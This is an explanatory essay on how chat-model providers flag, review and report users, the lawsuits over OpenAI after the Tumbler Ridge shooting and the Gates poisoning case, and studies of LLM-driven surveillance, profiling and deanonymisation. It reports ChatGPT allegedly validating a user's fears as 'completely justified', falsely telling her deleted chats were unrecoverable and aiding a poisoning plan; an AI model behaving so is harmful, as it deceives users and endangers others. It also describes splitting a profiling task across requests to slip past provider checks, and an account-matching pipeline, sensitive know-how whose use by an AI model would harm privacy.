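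According to O'Leary, OpenAI started revising its criteria several months before the letter, and therefore before the shooting. Reviewing the accounts banned under the old criteria might have led the company to Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary does not mention any such review.

It is unclear what the police would have done with a referral. TechCrunch reports that local officers had already been called to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs. She had also made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting, and posted about guns on Reddit. Officers who knew her might have taken a report from OpenAI more seriously. But the police had already had one warning sign, and another might not have stopped her.

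### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It accuses the company of negligence, selling a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. It wants an injunction and compensation, including the cost of a new school.

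The province is pursuing two claims. The first, that OpenAI should have called the police, concerns what the company's staff knew and decided, and would stand even if ChatGPT had refused every request. The second, that ChatGPT is a defective product, depends on what it told Van Rootselaar. The province does not know what ChatGPT said because OpenAI has refused to show it the conversations.

Victims' families and witnesses have filed dozens of separate lawsuits. Thirty were filed in September, after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to the province's premier in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", as The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* reports. They also claim that the company tells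 users suspended for dangerous behaviour how to regain access.

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. In court, OpenAI argues that the families' cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, gun laws and mental health care. The Standard notes that a Canadian court would probably award much less money.

### From an automatic flag to a police referral

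The process starts with a classifier, which scores how likely a message is to belong to a forbidden category. The provider chooses a cut-off and acts on messages that score above it. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes figures from Adam Raine's parents that show how much the cut-off matters. They say OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and only 23 above 90%.

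Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week the following April. A rule that counts flags over time could detect this trend even if no single message scored very high. But to apply it, the provider has to keep a record of what each user has said.

Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and can dismiss a flag, warn the user or close the account. They can miss a real danger or act on a false alarm. In the suit over a stalker's delusions, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that an automatic flag for "mass-casualty weapons" shut down her former boyfriend's account in August 2025. A human reviewer then restored it, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*. Police arrested him the following January on charges that included bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is right, the reviewer dismissed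 a correct warning.

A ban is easy to impose and to reverse, but it does little about the danger. The user can open another account or switch to a competitor, and the provider may no longer be able to see what she is planning. A police referral could lead to an intervention, but the provider cannot undo it once officers have the user's name and conversations.

This kind of scanning is mass surveillance, even when its only purpose is to prevent harm, because the classifier checks people nobody suspects of anything. To find one user who is planning a poisoning, the software has to check the messages of parents, gardeners and crime novelists too. If a company changed what the classifier looks for, much the same system could detect drug use or plans to join a protest. Users therefore depend on the company's rules, and on any law that limits those rules, to keep the search narrow.

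### Estimating a user's age

Providers also use software to estimate which users are children, because anyone can type in a false date of birth. The software bases its estimate on signs such as what a user asks about, when they are active and how long they have had the account.

Identifying teenagers is much easier than finding attackers because teenagers are common. Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the software identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 900 adults. It flags 135 people, two-thirds of whom are teenagers. A mistake also does less damage than a false report to the police. An adult mistaken for a teenager gets more restricted answers until they prove their age, which may require giving the company an identity document.

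A correct age estimate is only useful if the safeguards it triggers work. Raine's parents say that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, so a better guess at his age would not have helped him. CCDH's testers gave their age as 13 and still got replies that the group classed as harmful.

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 states are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, and that the company describes its age-specific protections as "industry-leading". Safety and privacy conflict here because, to treat teenagers differently without asking everyone for proof of age, OpenAI has to study the behaviour of adults as well.

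### Searching 1.2 billion users for attackers

The families' phrase about "reporting thousands" points to a real difficulty, which an example with invented rates can illustrate. Suppose a chat model has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in every 10 million is planning an attack, which makes 120 attackers. A detector finds 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The share of flagged people who are attackers is:

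$$\frac{120 \times 0.99}{120 \times 0.99 + 1{,}199{,}999{,}880 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{119}{1{,}200{,}119} \approx 0.0001$$

The detector flags about 1.2 million people, of whom about 119 are attackers. For each attacker, it flags about 10,000 people who are not planning an attack. These error rates are optimistic. A real detector would probably struggle to find 99% of attackers, because some never mention their plans to a chat model.

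Further review can greatly improve the result. Suppose human reviewers read the flagged messages, clear 99% of the innocent people and recognise 90% of the attackers. A second team then reads the full chat history of everyone who remains and does equally well.

| After this stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share who are attackers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Automatic flag | 119 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
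| Review of flagged messages | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Review of full chat history | 96 | 120 | 44% |

A list on which almost half the names are attackers would be very useful to the police. But to produce it, employees have read private messages from 1.2 million people, and the complete histories of about 12,000, in one week. At ten minutes a person, the first review alone takes 200,000 hours, a full week's work for 5,000 people. The reviews have also dismissed 23 of the attackers the detector found. If one of them kills somebody, the company's records will show that its staff read the messages and did nothing, which is roughly OpenAI's position over Tumbler Ridge.

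The calculation also assumes that the second team clears people as easily as the first. But the people who remain after the first review are the hardest to clear, such as a novelist who writes convincingly in a killer's voice. The final list would therefore probably contain more than 120 innocent people.

With a looser threshold for referral, the second team would miss fewer attackers but might clear only 95% of the innocent, so the company would report 600 innocent people a week. OpenAI's more flexible criteria presumably have a similar effect, though the real numbers could be very different. To judge the new threshold, an outsider would need to know how many users OpenAI refers and how many of those turn out to be dangerous.

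### Gates v. OpenAI and the duty to warn

In November 2026, James Gates, who works in cybersecurity in North Carolina, sued OpenAI over what he says was his wife's attempt to poison him. CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* describes his account. Cheryl Gates first used ChatGPT for work, later confided in it about their marriage, and then allegedly planned the poisoning with its help in the summer and autumn of 2025. He was violently ill for about three days that July, and two months later he found a handwritten note that listed poisonous substances and included a reminder to clear her ChatGPT conversations.

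No court has found that she poisoned him. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Quinn's *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him* reports that they lacked physical evidence but said there was evidence of "extensive research and planning". OpenAI says it has banned her and given police information for their investigation.

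Gates wants damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to detect and interrupt conversations in which users plan violence against specific people, according to Інше ТВ's *Чоловік показав ChatGPT своїй дружині* (2026). In his complaint, he also criticises ChatGPT for failing to "terminate and report" the conversations. If a company wrongly interrupts 1.2 million conversations, it annoys 0.1% of its users, but reporting those people to the police would overwhelm the police and frighten many innocent people. A detector can therefore be accurate enough for the order Gates wants but far too inaccurate for automatic referrals to the police.

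However, interrupting the conversation might not have protected him. His wife could have looked elsewhere for the same information, and he still would not have known that he was in danger. Jane Doe's application for an emergency order, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), went further. It asked the court to make OpenAI tell her if the man in her case tried to use ChatGPT again and, in some circumstances, notify the police and other potential victims named in his conversations. eWEEK reports that OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but, according to her lawyers, refused her other requests.

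American law does not usually require people to warn others about a third person's plans, but it makes an exception for some professionals. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them. Supporters of a similar duty for chat models can point out that users tell ChatGPT things they might once have told a therapist.

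The comparison is imperfect because a therapist meets the patient, can ask questions and has perhaps a few dozen patients, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read the messages of strangers. Supporters can reply that the duty need not require new scanning. OpenAI had already found Van Rootselaar's account and paid people to read it, so it only had to decide whether it could keep what they had learned to itself.

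This is a strong reply in her case, but such a duty would also change how companies behave. If they are liable only for what their reviewers know, they have a reason to review less, while liability for everything they could have found gives them a reason to report anyone who looks suspicious. A law could reduce both problems by setting a minimum standard of review and protecting companies that make reasonable judgements, though someone would still have to decide which judgements were reasonable.

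### False reports and people who stop talking

In the conversations that Gates has made public, his wife said she was afraid that he would poison her. ChatGPT told her that her fears were "completely justified", according to Quinn. Gates says they were baseless, but a reviewer who saw only her side could not have known whether that was true. If she had been right, warning her husband would have revealed to an abuser that his wife was reading about poisons. Telling the police might have been safer, but even an officer's visit to the house could have exposed her.

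Supporters can answer that police and social workers routinely deal with uncertain reports about families and are better placed than OpenAI to investigate them. A company can also wait for evidence from outside the chat. Bloomberg Government reports that Doe says she reported her former boyfriend to OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Dangerous people are much more common among users whom a potential victim has reported than among users in general, so a duty limited to those cases would produce far fewer false alarms. Such a duty would not have covered Van Rootselaar unless someone who knew her had contacted OpenAI.

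Shankar's *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* reports that OpenAI itself has warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and the possibility of one may stop people from talking at all. Someone who is horrified by unwanted violent thoughts and would never act on them might tell a chat model before telling a doctor, but he may tell nobody if he expects the company to call the police.

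It is hard to measure how often the fear of being reported keeps people from talking to a chat model, because a conversation that never takes place leaves no log. Supporters of reporting can argue that people still go to therapists, even though therapists have had a duty to protect others for decades. They can also propose limiting referrals to threats against other people and sending suicidal users to a helpline instead. Opponents can reply that therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, whereas many users of chat models probably don't know that anyone might read their messages. A prominent notice would be fairer to users, but it would also make more of them afraid of being reported.

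A notice would warn attackers too. Whoever wrote the note that Gates found was already thinking about how to hide the conversations. An attacker who expects a provider to scan for violence can run an open-weight model on their own computer, so scanning will mostly catch people who are careless, impulsive or unsure whether to go ahead. Those people may still be worth finding, since early intervention might change their minds.

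### Police access to stored conversations

Police can also request conversations when the provider hasn't reported anyone. According to Інше ТВ, investigators obtained Cheryl Gates's chat logs. Prosecutors in the Florida State University case reviewed the accused man's chat logs. American police generally need a warrant to read stored emails, but federal law lets email providers hand them over voluntarily in a life-threatening emergency. Congress wrote these rules decades before ChatGPT, and it is less clear how they apply to conversations with a chat model.

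These cases show that the police can get the logs, but not how often they ask or how many requests providers refuse. News reports also focus on murder cases, where few people object to a search. Requests about a user's immigration status or an abortion would be more controversial, and the user might never find out about them.

OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for Van Rootselaar's conversations, although it had given information about her to the police. The refusal may have protected the privacy of other people she mentioned, but it also protected OpenAI, which the province was preparing to sue. A company with so much at stake is a poor judge of whether privacy should outweigh a government's request, and a court could decide more fairly.

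Opponents of scanning worry that it makes the stored conversations more useful to the state. A list of users whom a company has already labelled as violent or unstable is easier to use than a million raw conversations. A government that already analyses data it buys from brokers would have an interest in such a list. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could also become a model for other governments, some of which describe peaceful protest as violence.

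Supporters of scanning can reply that providers store conversations anyway, so a ban on scanning would leave most of the material in storage. They can also accept strict rules, such as requiring a warrant for any non-emergency request. A warrant requirement would help, but only in countries whose courts are independent of the government.

Deleting conversations sooner would protect users everywhere, because a company can't give a government conversations it no longer has. Users also need to know whether deleted conversations can be recovered. Gates alleges in his complaint that ChatGPT told his wife that nobody could recover them, even with a subpoena, and he calls this "patently false". But early deletion would also reduce safety. A reviewer needs the full chat history to distinguish a novelist from an attacker, and the number of flags on Raine's account rose only over several months.

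## The argument that language models make mass surveillance cheap

The software that scans a provider's own conversations could also read any other messages that a government or company holds. Bruce Schneier, a security writer who teaches at Harvard, argued in December 2023 that such software would remove an old limit on how much the powerful can find out about everyone else. He did so in *AI and Mass Spying*, an essay for Slate and his blog, Schneier on Security, and expanded it for a law journal in 2026 as *AI and Spying*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

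1. Phones, payment cards, apps and websites already collect data about most people, and companies keep it.
2. Computers could process records of where people went and what they bought, but somebody still had to listen to or read what they said.
3. Language models can do that work, because they can summarise conversations and sort them by topic, and anyone with enough computers can run millions of copies.
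4. The cost of human labour was what kept governments and companies from reading everyone's conversations, so that limit disappears.

The argument's conclusion is about the cost of mass surveillance. Schneier also predicts that governments and companies will use the new ability, and this prediction needs a further assumption about their motives. He supplied one in an interview for Malwarebytes' *In conversation* (2024), where he said that everybody who can spy on people this way will do so, because it increases their power.

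### Surveillance and spying

Schneier uses the example of a private detective to explain the difference between surveillance and spying. A detective hired to spy on you bugs your home, taps your phone and reports what you said. A detective hired to put you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. People usually call both surveillance, but spying was the part that was hard to automate. A program can easily sort a list of phone locations, but until recently it could not reliably tell a threat from a joke between friends.

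Cheap storage had already changed surveillance in Schneier's narrow sense by letting watchers search past records and start without a suspect. For example, they can look for pairs of phones that moved towards each other, switched off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting. Schneier expects language models to make conversations searchable in the same way. A watcher could ask who discussed a subject last month, or whether anyone told a particular man to do what he did. To map an organisation, the watcher could look for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then find everyone those people passed the instructions on to.

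*The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) draws the line slightly differently, treating surveillance as gathering information and spying as interpreting it successfully. If a model concludes from a woman's purchases that she is about to leave her husband, this is surveillance under Schneier's definition, because the model read no conversation, but spying under Yank-Jacobs's. The difference matters legally because a rule that protects only the content of conversations would allow the model to draw this conclusion.

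Spying used to take a lot of labour. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and up to 190,000 informants. Together they made up less than 2% of the population, but that was still roughly one watcher for every 60 people, far more than most governments could afford or recruit. Schneier made the same point to Malwarebytes by saying that about 10% of East Germans spied on the other 90%, but historians' usual figures are much lower.

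### Video and other personal data

In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union applies the argument to cameras. He points out that nobody wants to pay police officers to stand on every block when almost nothing happens there. A camera can record the block cheaply, but the recording is of little use unless someone watches it.

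Older video software was trained to recognise each kind of object from a large set of pictures, and could find only those objects. Newer systems, called vision language models, take in both images and text, and can draw on general knowledge from their training. Stanley suggests that such a model might recognise a zebra even if its training included no pictures of one, because the training text described zebras as looking like striped horses. Users can also make requests in ordinary words, such as for an alert when the dog jumps on the couch or, in one of Stanley's more troubling examples, when a Black man enters the neighbourhood.

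Intelligence officers already use tools that can search video for two men handing over a bag or for a recently repainted car, according to a Financial Times report that Schneier (2026) quotes in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. Older tools offered only a few dozen preset searches.

Stanley estimated in 2025 that analysing an hour of video cost roughly 10 cents. At that price, analysing a full day of video from one camera costs $2.40, much less than paying a guard. But China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to Schneier's newsletter, and analysing video from all of them around the clock would still cost about $1.4 billion a day, or more than $500 billion a year. A government could spend far less by analysing video only when something moves, or by searching only the recordings made near an incident.

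The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that AI dramatically reduces the time and labour needed to process personal data in general, which makes it easier for governments and companies to act on what they collect. EFF wants a complete ban on government use of face recognition but only restrictions on private use. It also opposes government use of AI to monitor the viewpoints people express on social media.

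### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Text is much cheaper to analyse than video. Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day, and each message is 40 tokens long:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 50 \times 40 = 2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens a day}$$

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. At $2 per million input tokens, reading all the messages costs $4,000 a day, or less than half a cent per person.

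Forty tokens is about 30 English words, so the messages contain 1.5 billion words. People reading 250 words a minute would need 100,000 hours, or 12,500 eight-hour shifts, to read them. At $15 an hour, they would cost $1.5 million a day, 375 times as much as the model. Even at $1 an hour, they would cost 25 times as much.

The price of $2 is realistic. Anthropic's *Pricing* listed it for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in December 2026, and other models on that list and on OpenAI's *Pricing* cost much less:

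| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading the messages for a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $4,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $200 |

Both companies halve these prices for work that doesn't need immediate results, which usually includes searching stored messages. Prices can also fall quickly. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the company cut Luna's input price from $1 to $0.20 in July 2026. That cut would have reduced the daily bill from $2,000 to $400.

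However, the sum leaves out the cost of the model's output and instructions. A 100-token note on what the model finds about each person adds $1,000 a day at Sonnet 5.5's output price. A 200-token instruction adds $400 a day if the watcher sends each person's messages together, but $20,000 a day if every message goes separately (less with the discounts that providers give for repeated text).

Reading messages in context costs more, but a message like "Do it tonight" means little without the earlier ones. Reading a month of messages every day instead of one day's would raise the basic bill from $4,000 to about $120,000. Phone calls are expensive too. OpenAI's cheaper transcription services cost $0.003 to $0.006 a minute, so if each person talks for 30 minutes a day, transcription costs $90,000 to $180,000.

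Someone also has to check the results. If the model flags 1% of people each day and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, the checking takes about 208 shifts and costs $25,000 at $15 an hour. That cost is more than six times the original bill for the model, but 208 shifts is less than 2% of 12,500.

These additions could bring the total to more than $300,000 a day, not counting the cost of collecting and storing the messages. A national government could easily afford this, but a small town's police force could not. The figures are for a watcher that buys the service from a provider. A secret police force might prefer to run an open-weight model on its own computers so that no foreign company sees the messages. It would then pay for hardware and electricity.

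### What keyword search could already do

Governments could already automate some of this work without language models. They have long searched messages for particular words. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2022, in a passage that PromptRiskDB quotes, that machine learning was increasingly automating mass surveillance. Schneier's claim that spying needed human labour is therefore too strong if it means that computers could do nothing useful with conversations.

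Schneier replies that keyword searches are coarse and easy to evade. A search for "protest" misses "see you all in the square at noon" and finds people who want to protest about a parking fine. Older classifiers could do better, but somebody usually had to label many examples for each new subject, whereas an analyst can describe a new subject to a language model in one sentence. Schneier thinks poor keyword data is also why Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages to personalise advertisements, though this is his inference about the company's motives.

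Language models can replace skill as well as time. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) gives the example of identifying a writer's native language, which most people could not do however long they had. It suggests that agents, which can plan and gather information on their own, could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts.

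Still, crude tools are enough for some purposes. Schneier himself says Chinese censorship relies on fairly naive keyword searches. A government that only wants to stop a slogan from spreading may gain little from a language model, but one that wants to find people who are starting to doubt its rule could gain a great deal. People can also adapt by using private codes. If two friends agree in person that "the cake is ready" means a meeting will go ahead, a model is no more likely than a human analyst to decode the message.

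### Access to conversations

Access to data may limit mass surveillance more than the cost of reading it does. Schneier's claim that the data already exist is more convincing for locations, purchases and contacts, which phones and payment cards record automatically, than for private conversations, which spying in his sense requires. Some messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading the messages it carries. Schneier wrote in 2023 that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening, but "the conversations just aren't being saved yet".

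He accepts that access matters. He told Malwarebytes that he could put a camera in front of his own house but could not get his neighbours' email, so cheap analysis mostly helps organisations that are already powerful. Some of these organisations have access to conversations. Employers can often read their staff's work email, and chat-model providers store what users tell them. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points out that American foreign intelligence programmes collect enormous quantities of Americans' communications, including their content, without a warrant. The government does not call this mass domestic surveillance, because Americans are not the programmes' targets.

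Cheap analysis also gives watchers a reason to collect more data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in an essay that Yank-Jacobs quotes. Recording every conversation in a public square is a waste of money if nobody has time to listen, but it becomes worthwhile if a model can transcribe and search the recordings. Access may therefore limit surveillance less in the future than it does now. Encryption is an exception, because to read encrypted messages a government would have to break into people's phones or force companies to weaken their products, and both are harder than buying more computing power.

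### Errors, intimidation and false accusations

Language models miss or misread information and sometimes invent it. Schneier acknowledges this but replies that people make mistakes too, and that AI is improving much faster than people are. This comparison omits that different analysts make different mistakes and may notice each other's. If an agency uses one model on a whole population and the model misreads the slang of one region, it may make the same mistake about everyone who lives there.

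A model's errors matter less to the watcher when the targets are more common. Schneier suggests that a model could find everyone who is plotting a crime or planning to attend a political protest. A search for plotters mostly flags innocent people because plotters are so rare, but protesters are much more common. Suppose 20,000 of the million people plan to attend a protest, and a model finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 18,000 protesters and 19,600 other people, so nearly half the people it flags are planning to protest. A mediocre model is therefore much more useful for suppressing a protest movement than for preventing terrorism.

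A government that wants to intimidate people may not need even this much accuracy, because people only have to believe that the system works. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney argue that people who think they are being watched censor themselves and conform, and that uncertainty strengthens the effect. They quote Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, who said that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting".

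This reply has a limit, because if a system accused people at random, obedience would not protect them and they would have less reason to obey. Intimidation probably works best when the system is often right, or when nobody outside the government can find out how often it is wrong.

Errors also hurt the people a system wrongly names. Schneier reports that Google's AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and that he has sued. MacIsaac could challenge the claim because it was public. If a secret police force's model wrongly describes a woman as a protest organiser, she may lose her job without learning why. Stanley warns that an unreliable model can still be good enough that its users stop checking its answers, which could lead to false accusations. A more accurate model would reduce this danger but reveal more about everyone else.

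Schneier and Penney's largest claim is that "social progress becomes impossible" if AI surveillance discourages people from trying things that are illegal or widely considered immoral. They point out that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana use were once both, and that opinion changed only after some people had tried them anyway, mostly out of sight. Their examples don't support so strong a claim, since police in many countries watched and arrested gay people for decades and attitudes still changed. More complete surveillance could well delay such changes or prevent some of them, but Schneier and Penney say themselves that it has no real precedent, so the size of the effect can't be estimated from history.

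### Whether law can replace the limit set by cost

Governments can also forbid uses of technology that they could easily afford. Schneier agrees in his 2023 essay that a society could prohibit mass spying, but he doubts that it will, because nobody has done much to limit mass surveillance. He is more hopeful about the long term, and in the Malwarebytes interview he compared surveillance to sending five-year-olds up chimneys, which people once accepted. The possibility of a ban does not contradict his conclusion about cost, but it weakens his prediction that everybody who can spy on people will.

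Yet the cost of surveillance used to protect people even where the law did not. An agency with 100 analysts has to choose whose messages to read, however much the law permits. If a model can read everyone's messages, only the law protects people, and courts or legislators have to enforce it against agencies that work in secret. The law also has gaps. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (2026), Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and campaign group, urges Congress to stop the government from using AI on information about Americans that it bought or collected without a warrant.

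Public support for such rules is broad, but many people feel resigned. In a 2023 Pew poll cited by Yank-Jacobs, 71% of Americans were concerned about how the government used their data, but 61% doubted that anything they did would make a difference.

Schneier and Penney propose bans on face recognition, limits on tracking people and keeping their data, and restrictions on the most invasive uses of AI. Limits on keeping data are especially useful because they work no matter how expensive or accurate the models are. If a phone company has to delete location records after a month, nobody can use those records to find out where a customer was last year.

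### The same task in an office and a secret police bureau

AI companies could also try to prevent surveillance by training models to refuse it, but this is harder than training them to refuse advice on poisoning someone. A question about poisons at least shows what kind of harm is possible. The request "Group these messages by topic and list who raised each one" could come from a hotel that wants to understand its guests' complaints or from a secret police bureau that wants to find dissidents. Answering it well takes the same skill in both cases. The cases differ in whose messages they are, how the customer got them and what happens to the people on the list, which the model usually cannot check.

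To show that AI can summarise and sort conversations, Schneier's *AI and Spying* cites ordinary commercial products, including a service that summarises meetings and a car company's system that uses Google's Gemini to categorise passengers' conversations and warn of risky situations. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for high-volume "classification, extraction, and routing", which businesses need for support tickets and invoices. A company that removed these abilities from its models would lose many of its customers.

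Some government uses fall between routine office work and the work of secret police. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe in *Crypto-Gram* how an agency in the US health department hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those that conflict with the administration's ideology. The applicants expected officials to read these documents, and agencies have always had to follow the government's policies. Schneier and Sanders accept that the objection is more to the policy than to the use of AI. A ban on sorting documents would stop ordinary administration, but a provider could enforce a narrower ban on sorting people by their political opinions only if it knew what the sorting was for.

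Providers can still look for warning signs, such as a customer who uploads thousands of private messages and asks which senders criticise the president. This would catch careless customers, but a careful one could have the model translate the messages in one request, summarise them in another and rate each sender's "attitude to management" in a third, then combine the results with ordinary software. Vetting customers would help more, at least with large government contracts, although an agency could buy access through a front company. Strict rules would also affect people with good reasons to sort other people's messages, such as journalists with a leaked archive or lawyers searching a company's email for evidence of fraud.

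None of these measures works on an open-weight model that the watcher runs privately. Schneier makes this point about cyberattacks and advice on poisoning, and predicts that restrictions on the leading companies' models will delay misuse by only a few months. The problem is probably worse for surveillance. Sorting short messages takes much less ability than planning a cyberattack, so a government can use a small model that is already available.

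## Experiments on what models can infer about people

Schneier assumes that a language model can learn something useful from what people write. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Memorization*, the first large study of attribute inference, which means guessing facts about a person from text that does not state them.

One of their examples is a comment about a nasty junction where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment did not name a city, but GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

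### Guessing personal facts from Reddit comments

The researchers took 520 profiles from the discussion site Reddit, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two researchers read the comments, recorded what they could work out about eight personal attributes, and rated how sure they were. They did not ask the users for the true answers. The main test used the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain of. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and look things up online in difficult cases, while the models had only the comments and their dates.

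GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---:|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Current location | 86.2% |
| Age (within about five years) | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 62.5% |

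The location result is more impressive than the sex result because GPT-4 had to name a place without a list of options, while random guessing would get sex right half the time. The income figure is based on only 40 labels.

"Correct" here means that GPT-4 agreed with a human reader. If both assumed that a nurse was a woman, the answer counted as correct even if the nurse was a man. The readers could label only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight for each of 520 people) with reasonable certainty. The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful reader could infer from the comments. Someone who wanted all eight facts about everybody would also get many guesses based on much less evidence, and the study does not show how many of those would be right.

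A smaller test avoided the first problem by using a dataset that already recorded each author's sex. GPT-4 read 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people and correctly inferred the sex of 90.2% of them. The best specialised program in a 2018 competition had scored 82.2% on a similar sample.

Labelling the Reddit profiles took the two researchers 112 hours in total. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,240, so GPT-4 was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. This comparison somewhat overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the researchers ran eight requests at a time and because they were building an answer key, which takes more care than someone doing surveillance might take. Even if the saving is overstated tenfold, GPT-4 is still ten times cheaper.

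Later studies have tested models on more than comments and found better ways to check their answers. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from the social network X and let them look up the accounts. They tested the models on 1,384 survey participants and describe the accuracy as reasonable. They also warn that the models may show gender and political bias when an account has little activity, presumably because a model relies on stereotypes when it has little evidence.

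In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) had 465 volunteers install an app that, with their permission, could read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten of their photos. A language model drew conclusions from this material, which the volunteers often judged accurate and intrusive. Some conclusions were about the volunteers' friends and relatives, who had not consented. The researchers used modest computers and an older open-weight model, so they expect a data broker could do better.

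### Matching anonymous accounts to names

Deanonymisation links an account without a real name to the person behind it, which takes more than knowing that the person is a married engineer in Melbourne. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models can do this on a large scale.

For their main test, the researchers found 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which show their real names, from their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tested whether their system could find each person's account again among about 89,000.

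The system works in four stages. A model first summarises what each person's writing reveals about them, and software uses the summaries to shortlist similar accounts. A model then compares the shortlisted accounts with the target more closely and either chooses one or abstains. Finally, the system gives each choice a confidence score, so that an operator can discard the doubtful ones. Discarding more choices raises precision but lowers recall.

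The researchers compared this with a technique that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008, which matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public IMDb profiles. They also ran two tests in which they split one Reddit user's comments into two accounts and tried to match them.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older technique at 99% precision |
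|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit user before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |
| Reddit user in different film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |

In the first test, 45.1% recall at 99% precision means that the system found about 445 of the 987 people and named the wrong account four or five times. The recall figure is unstable because it depends on so few errors, which may be why the researchers' separate analysis of different pool sizes gives 33.0% for the same pool at the same precision. Both figures are far above the older technique's 0.1%.

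The older technique was at a disadvantage because it needs structured data, such as lists of ratings, and people's comments are unstructured. That also makes the result important, since most of what people write online is ordinary prose. The model's closer comparison mattered most. Without it, recall at 99% precision in the first test fell from 45.1% to 4.4%.

In the film test, the system's success depended heavily on how much users had revealed. At 90% precision, it matched only 3.1% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

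Lermen and colleagues also gave AI agents a description of a person and let them search the web for that person's name. The agents named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. They did much worse on 36 Reddit users who had discussed their careers, naming nine correctly and one incorrectly. Once the researchers had removed direct identifiers, many of those users' comments could have come from almost any software engineer.

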